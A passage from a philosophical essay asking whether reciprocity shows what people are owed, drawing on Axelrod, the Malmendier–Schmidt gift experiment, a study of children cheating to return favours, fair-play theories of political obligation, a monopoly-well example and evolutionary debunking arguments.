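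This is a good argument against everyone being a saint, but a weaker argument that Ben's conduct determines what he is owed. The Golden Rule doesn't clearly require Anna to keep helping Ben, because she should also ask what she would want in Carl's place, and she would want someone to stop Ben. Kant made a related complaint that a convicted criminal could use the rule to argue with his judge. Once Anna considers everyone her choice affects, she may well refuse to help Ben, but she would be doing it for Carl's sake. Axelrod's reasoning is similar. He defends retaliation by its effects on everyone, so if forgiving Ben did everyone more good, he would have to recommend forgiveness.

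Mackie declined to draw a moral rule from the birds. He wrote that there is "no simple transition from 'is' to 'ought'", and he thought that saints were in any case too rare to do much damage, since two thousand years of preaching had produced so few. Others are bolder. Pigliucci, in *The Ethics of Tit-for-Tat*, a magazine article from 2001, said that tit for tat "always wins" when players meet repeatedly, which is untrue, and concluded that science has something to say about the best ethical rules. But his evidence shows only that fairness is often the smart choice, meaning the one that benefits the chooser. To get from there to a conclusion about what people are owed, one needs an argument like this:

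1. Norms of reciprocity exist because they sustain cooperation.
2. What sustains cooperation shows what people are owed.
3. Therefore norms of reciprocity show what people are owed.

The first premise is roughly right, though Efferson and colleagues doubt that repeated dealings were enough to produce cooperation. The second premise is much more doubtful. By the folk theorem, cooperation can last on almost any terms, so the premise would make almost any terms just. It also fits poorly with ordinary cases where people return what they receive but someone still doesn't get what they are owed.

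### Favours repaid at someone else's expense

One of Axelrod's own examples counts against the second premise. A company with only one large competitor charges high prices, expecting the competitor to do the same. Each company returns the other's restraint by not cutting its prices, the arrangement lasts, and their customers pay more. But nobody thinks either company owes the other a high price.

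In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) found that a small gift can have a similar effect between strangers. In each round of their experiment, one subject chose between two producers' products for a client. She earned a fixed wage and had instructions to choose whatever was best for the client. Each product was a gamble with two equally likely payoffs, so it was usually easy to tell which was better. Before she chose, one producer could keep a token or give it to her, which doubled it. The subjects were anonymous, the groups changed every round, and neither the client nor the producers learned which product she picked, so she had nothing to gain by returning the gift.

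When gifts were impossible, the decision makers chose this producer's product 34 percent of the time, which was also how often the clients preferred it. They chose it 68 percent of the time after a gift and 21 percent if he kept the token. In some rounds his product was so much worse that no client wanted it, yet decision makers who had received the gift chose it in almost half of them. When other subjects bought for themselves, fewer than 5 percent chose such a bad product after a gift.

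Almost all the decision makers agreed that the producer wanted to influence them, and most doubted that he was trying to be nice. Their estimates of how often they had served the client well were almost exactly right. Telling the client about the gift and the choice made little difference, and tripling the gift made it less effective, perhaps because decision makers then took it for granted. Malmendier and Schmidt conclude that a gift triggers a sense of obligation whatever the giver intended and whoever pays for the return. In other settings, social pressure may also lead people to return favours, and *Rethinking Reciprocity* (Malmendier, 2014) points out that the leading theories leave this out.

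A defender of reciprocity can say that the decision maker did owe the producer something, but that she should have repaid it from her own resources. That seems right. The steward of the threshing barn was in the same position when Anna, who had mended his roof, asked him to move her up the list. He may have owed her a day's work, but the places on the list weren't his to give away. To use this reply, though, we have to know what belongs to the client or to the other farmers, and we can't learn that from the history of favours between two other people.

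Children feel the same pull. Tietz, Warneken and Grueneisen (2025), in *Children Cheat to Return a Favor*, first told stories to 48 children aged five to eight. In the stories, a child could peek during a guessing game to win a sticker for another child. The children rated peeking as bad or very bad, even when the other child had earlier shared a sticker with the one who peeked. Only five ever advised peeking.

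The researchers then put 184 children in that position. Each child had a partner who had won two stickers and either shared one or kept both. Later, alone in the room, the child could cheat by peeking to win a sticker for the partner. In all three rounds, children were more likely to cheat if the partner had shared. They cheated most in the last round, which they knew was the last, so they probably weren't hoping for another favour. In a second game, played with a die, children who had received a sticker reported more lucky rolls for their partner than chance would produce, but the difference from the other group was not statistically significant.

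The children in the first study condemned cheating when they were bystanders, but those in the second cheated when they were in debt themselves. This difference is a reason to trust the bystander's judgement over the debtor's feeling, as Adam Smith did with resentment.

### Benefits nobody asked for

Sometimes it is unclear whether someone who has benefited owes anything. In 1955 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed that people who restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, which applies if the enterprise is just and people have accepted its benefits. Morris's theory of punishment rests on the same idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* traces to the *Crito*. There Socrates suggests that by escaping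 he would enjoy the benefits of other citizens' obedience without bearing the burden.

Nozick denied that people can put you in their debt simply by benefiting you. In an example quoted in the Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society*, some of your 364 adult neighbours find a public address system and post a list assigning each person, including you, a day to run it. People play records, read the news and tell amusing stories, and you sometimes enjoy listening. Everyone does their part for 138 days, and then your turn comes. The scheme will fail if people skip their days, so by the second premise you owe a day. Nozick thought you owe nothing, since you might well prefer a free day to all the broadcasts put together.

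The American philosopher A. John Simmons answered that a principle of fair play can survive the example if it covers only people who accept benefits, not those who merely receive them. But then it covers very little of what a state provides. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* explains, people can hardly be said to accept national defence or a peaceful environment, which they get whether they want them or not. Someone who calls the emergency services accepts a benefit and may owe something for it, but not everybody calls them, so this can't explain a general duty to obey the law.

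The political theorist George Klosko replies that merely receiving a benefit creates no duty if the benefit is trivial or optional, like entertainment. But he calls defence and public order "presumptive" benefits, meaning goods that people need whatever else they want, and he thinks that those who receive them must do their share. Christopher Wellman and Simmons object that this duty comes from the importance of the goods, not from having received them. If you must help to provide defence because your neighbours can't live safely without it, you would have to help even if they had never done anything for you.

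I think the importance of the good explains our reactions better than reciprocity does. If the neighbours had spent their 138 days building a flood wall, most people would expect you to take your turn, even though you had asked for neither the wall nor the records and the neighbours would have given up the same number of days.

Even if receiving a benefit creates an obligation to give something back, it may not settle what form the return should take. Jiafeng Zhu and Brookes Brown argue that people who benefit should be free to choose. In one of their cases, John runs on walkways that his neighbours clean every Saturday, and he bakes cakes for them instead of joining in. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, sees nothing wrong with this, but he thinks that freedom to choose causes problems in harder cases. Dolores's neighbours take turns driving their children to school,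 and Dolores, who dislikes driving, gives them a poem in return. She may think that the poem took as much effort as the driving, but a neighbour who doesn't care for it will disagree.

Letting the benefactors choose the return is no better. Clara enjoys the look of the trees that her neighbours have trimmed, and they demand that she paint the firehouse in return. Klosko thinks this can be unfair even if painting is no more work than trimming, because the neighbours chose both their own task and hers. For large schemes such as national defence, he wants citizens to decide everyone's contribution democratically and then follow the law, partly because people tend to judge their own contributions generously. That may well be the best solution available, but a vote gives everyone an equal say regardless of past favours, so an impartial procedure sets the terms on which people must return benefits.

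### An honest dealer on harsh terms

Suppose Nora owns the only well in a dry valley. A family can harvest 100 sacks with her water and nothing without it. She charges 60 sacks, and supplying the water takes work worth 2 sacks. She is otherwise a model trading partner who delivers on time, never gives short measure and keeps to the agreed price during a drought. The families pay promptly in return. If one family brings only 50 sacks, it has broken the pattern, and its neighbours may think Nora is justified in cutting off its water.

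Most of us would still say the families are owed better terms. Nora's good conduct doesn't answer their complaint, because her price doesn't depend on it. If somebody dug a second well and competed for customers, the price would fall towards 2 sacks, even if Nora were no more honest and the families treated her no better.

Whether reciprocity condemns Nora's price depends on how we measure the return. Measured by work, she takes 60 sacks for 2 sacks' worth, which isn't like for like. Measured by benefit, she gives each family 100 sacks and takes 60, which looks generous. Becker's requirement of a proportional return is compatible with either measure, so to choose between them we already need a view about how much she may fairly charge for owning the only well.

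In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) offers a test that rules out some bad bargains. An exchange is productive only if it leaves the buyer better off than if the seller had nothing to do with him. A shopkeeper who pays a racketeer to leave his windows alone gains nothing by this test, and neither does a blackmailer's victim. If Nora had diverted a stream that used to water the fields and then sold the water back, the families would be paying her for relief from a harm she had caused. But if she dug the well herself and took water that nobody else could reach, the bargain passes the test because the families are 40 sacks better off than they would be without her.

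Even Nozick doesn't let Nora charge whatever she likes. Later in the book he argues that nobody may take over the only water hole in a desert and set any price, and that the same limit applies to an owner whose water hole is the only one that hasn't dried up. His reason is that property rights must not leave other people worse off than they would be if the thing had no owner, whatever the owner's record as a trader.

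Harsh terms can also govern a whole society. Axelrod imagines one in which everyone can see who ranks above whom, by height for example. People help those below them only every other time, and never again help anyone below them who refuses even once. They accept the same treatment from those above them. Like Eve, a short person would only lose by rebelling alone. The tall follow this pattern reliably, so a short person can learn from it how she will be treated, but not what she is owed.

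The second premise would be much more plausible if it covered only cooperation on fair terms and at nobody else's expense, but we would then have to know which terms are fair before we could use it.

### What an evolutionary origin proves

Some philosophers use the evolutionary origin of reciprocity to argue against relying on it. If we feel that we must return favours because ancestors who felt this way left more descendants, we would have the feeling whether or not it was correct. Darwin suggested that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

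The philosopher Sharon Street makes an argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or right whatever anybody thinks. Two of the judgements she lists as probably encouraged by natural selection are that we have a reason to treat people well if they have treated us well, and that we have a reason to shun or punish people who have deliberately harmed us.

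Street argues that a realist must say either that natural selection had nothing to do with the moral truth or that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive. If the first is right, it would be a remarkable coincidence if natural selection had led us to the truth. The second is a scientific claim, and Street thinks it is a poor one because there is a simpler explanation. People who felt they had to return favours got more help, so the feeling spread, and this would have happened whether or not the feeling was correct.

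Street thinks that our reasons depend on what we value, so people who still value reciprocity after careful reflection have a reason to return favours. Her argument therefore gives Anna no cause to stop repaying Ben, but it does imply that the strength of Anna's gratitude isn't evidence of a moral fact that would hold whatever people valued.

In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), the psychologist Joshua Greene made a narrower argument. He argued that retributive judgements come from anger, which evolved because it made people less likely to exploit one another, and that philosophers invent principles to justify these judgements. He compared the philosophers to a woman who gives a different reason for liking each man she dates, when her dating history shows that she likes very tall men. Greene thinks that judgements about consequences rely more on reasoning and deserve more trust, and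 that we should punish people only when it does some good.

Arguments like these may undermine impartial principles as well. Greene prefers principles that aim at people's happiness. These assume that suffering is bad, and natural selection can explain that belief as easily as almost any other. The philosopher Guy Kahane argued in 2011 that once we debunk some moral beliefs in this way, it is hard to avoid debunking all of them. Selim Berker objected in 2009 that Greene has to assume that certain features of a situation, such as whether a harm takes place at close quarters, don't matter morally. That assumption is itself a moral judgement, and once we have made it, the facts about evolution and the brain add very little to the argument.

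The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that moral principles can extend beyond the reciprocity they grew out of. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he accepts that ethics began with care for relatives and reciprocity, but he compares reasoning to an escalator, which may take people further than they expected when they stepped on. Suppose Anna wants the village to condemn Ben for cheating her. She has to say that he cheated someone who had kept her word, because her neighbours have no special interest in Anna herself. By the same reasoning, Anna does wrong if she cheats Carl, and it is hard to see why the principle should apply only within the village. In 2012 Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek added that natural selection is unlikely to have favoured equal concern for distant strangers, so people who accept such concern have probably reasoned their way to it.

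This may be only partly right, because some impartiality could have evolved too. In Scientific American's *The Origins of Human Morality*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that early humans who had to hunt together came to see their roles as interchangeable. Anyone who chased or speared the antelope had to meet the same standard as anyone else in that role, and the partners deserved equal shares. A person who hadn't helped deserved nothing, and outsiders weren't part of the moral community. If Tomasello is right, the idea that partners are equals evolved much as reciprocity did, and Singer's escalator might explain only its extension to strangers. Kahane also replied in 2014 that equal concern for everyone is empty without some view of what is good for people, which brings back the belief that suffering is bad.

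An evolutionary origin doesn't by itself show that a judgement is mistaken. Natural selection also gave us a rough ability to count, which we trust because miscounting predators was dangerous. A judgement is more doubtful if it responds to something that the person making it would call irrelevant. The decision makers in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment could see which product was better for the client, and the gift of two tokens did nothing to improve the worse one. Such evidence casts doubt on particular feelings of debt, but not on the rest of morality.

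### Where reciprocity is good evidence

Many reciprocal judgements pass that test. Suppose Anna and Ben have farms of equal size, which they came by honestly, and either could easily find another partner. They have traded days of work at harvest for ten years, and Anna has given 30 days and Ben 12. She has a strong claim to more help, and an impartial judge would probably agree. Because the two are roughly equals, either could have turned down bad terms, so it is reasonable to think that trading day for day suits them both.

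The count of days given means much less if the starting point was unfair. Suppose Ben's farm is half the size of Anna's because her grandfather moved the boundary stones one night. Ben has to hire himself out in the summer to make up the difference, so he has fewer days to give. He has given 12 days to her 30, but she has time to be generous partly because she is farming his land.

The count also has to be accurate, and people are bad at keeping count. In the gift experiment, decision makers correctly estimated that they had chosen what the client wanted 64 percent of the time, but they thought other decision makers had done so only 58 percent of the time. Klosko notes that even people who want to contribute fairly can easily misjudge what fairness requires of them. The finger-pressing experiment suggests that people may also undercount the harm they do. Anna and Ben would do better to write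 the days down and ask Dora to settle any disagreement.

Ben's record gives Anna a reason to ask for his help before she offers any more of her own. It also gives her a reason to hesitate before lending him her plough, but it has no bearing on whether she should pull him out of the river if he falls in.

Even an accurate count between equals needs interpreting. If Ben spent four of those harvests in bed with a broken leg, the figures are still 30 and 12, but he has not taken advantage of her.
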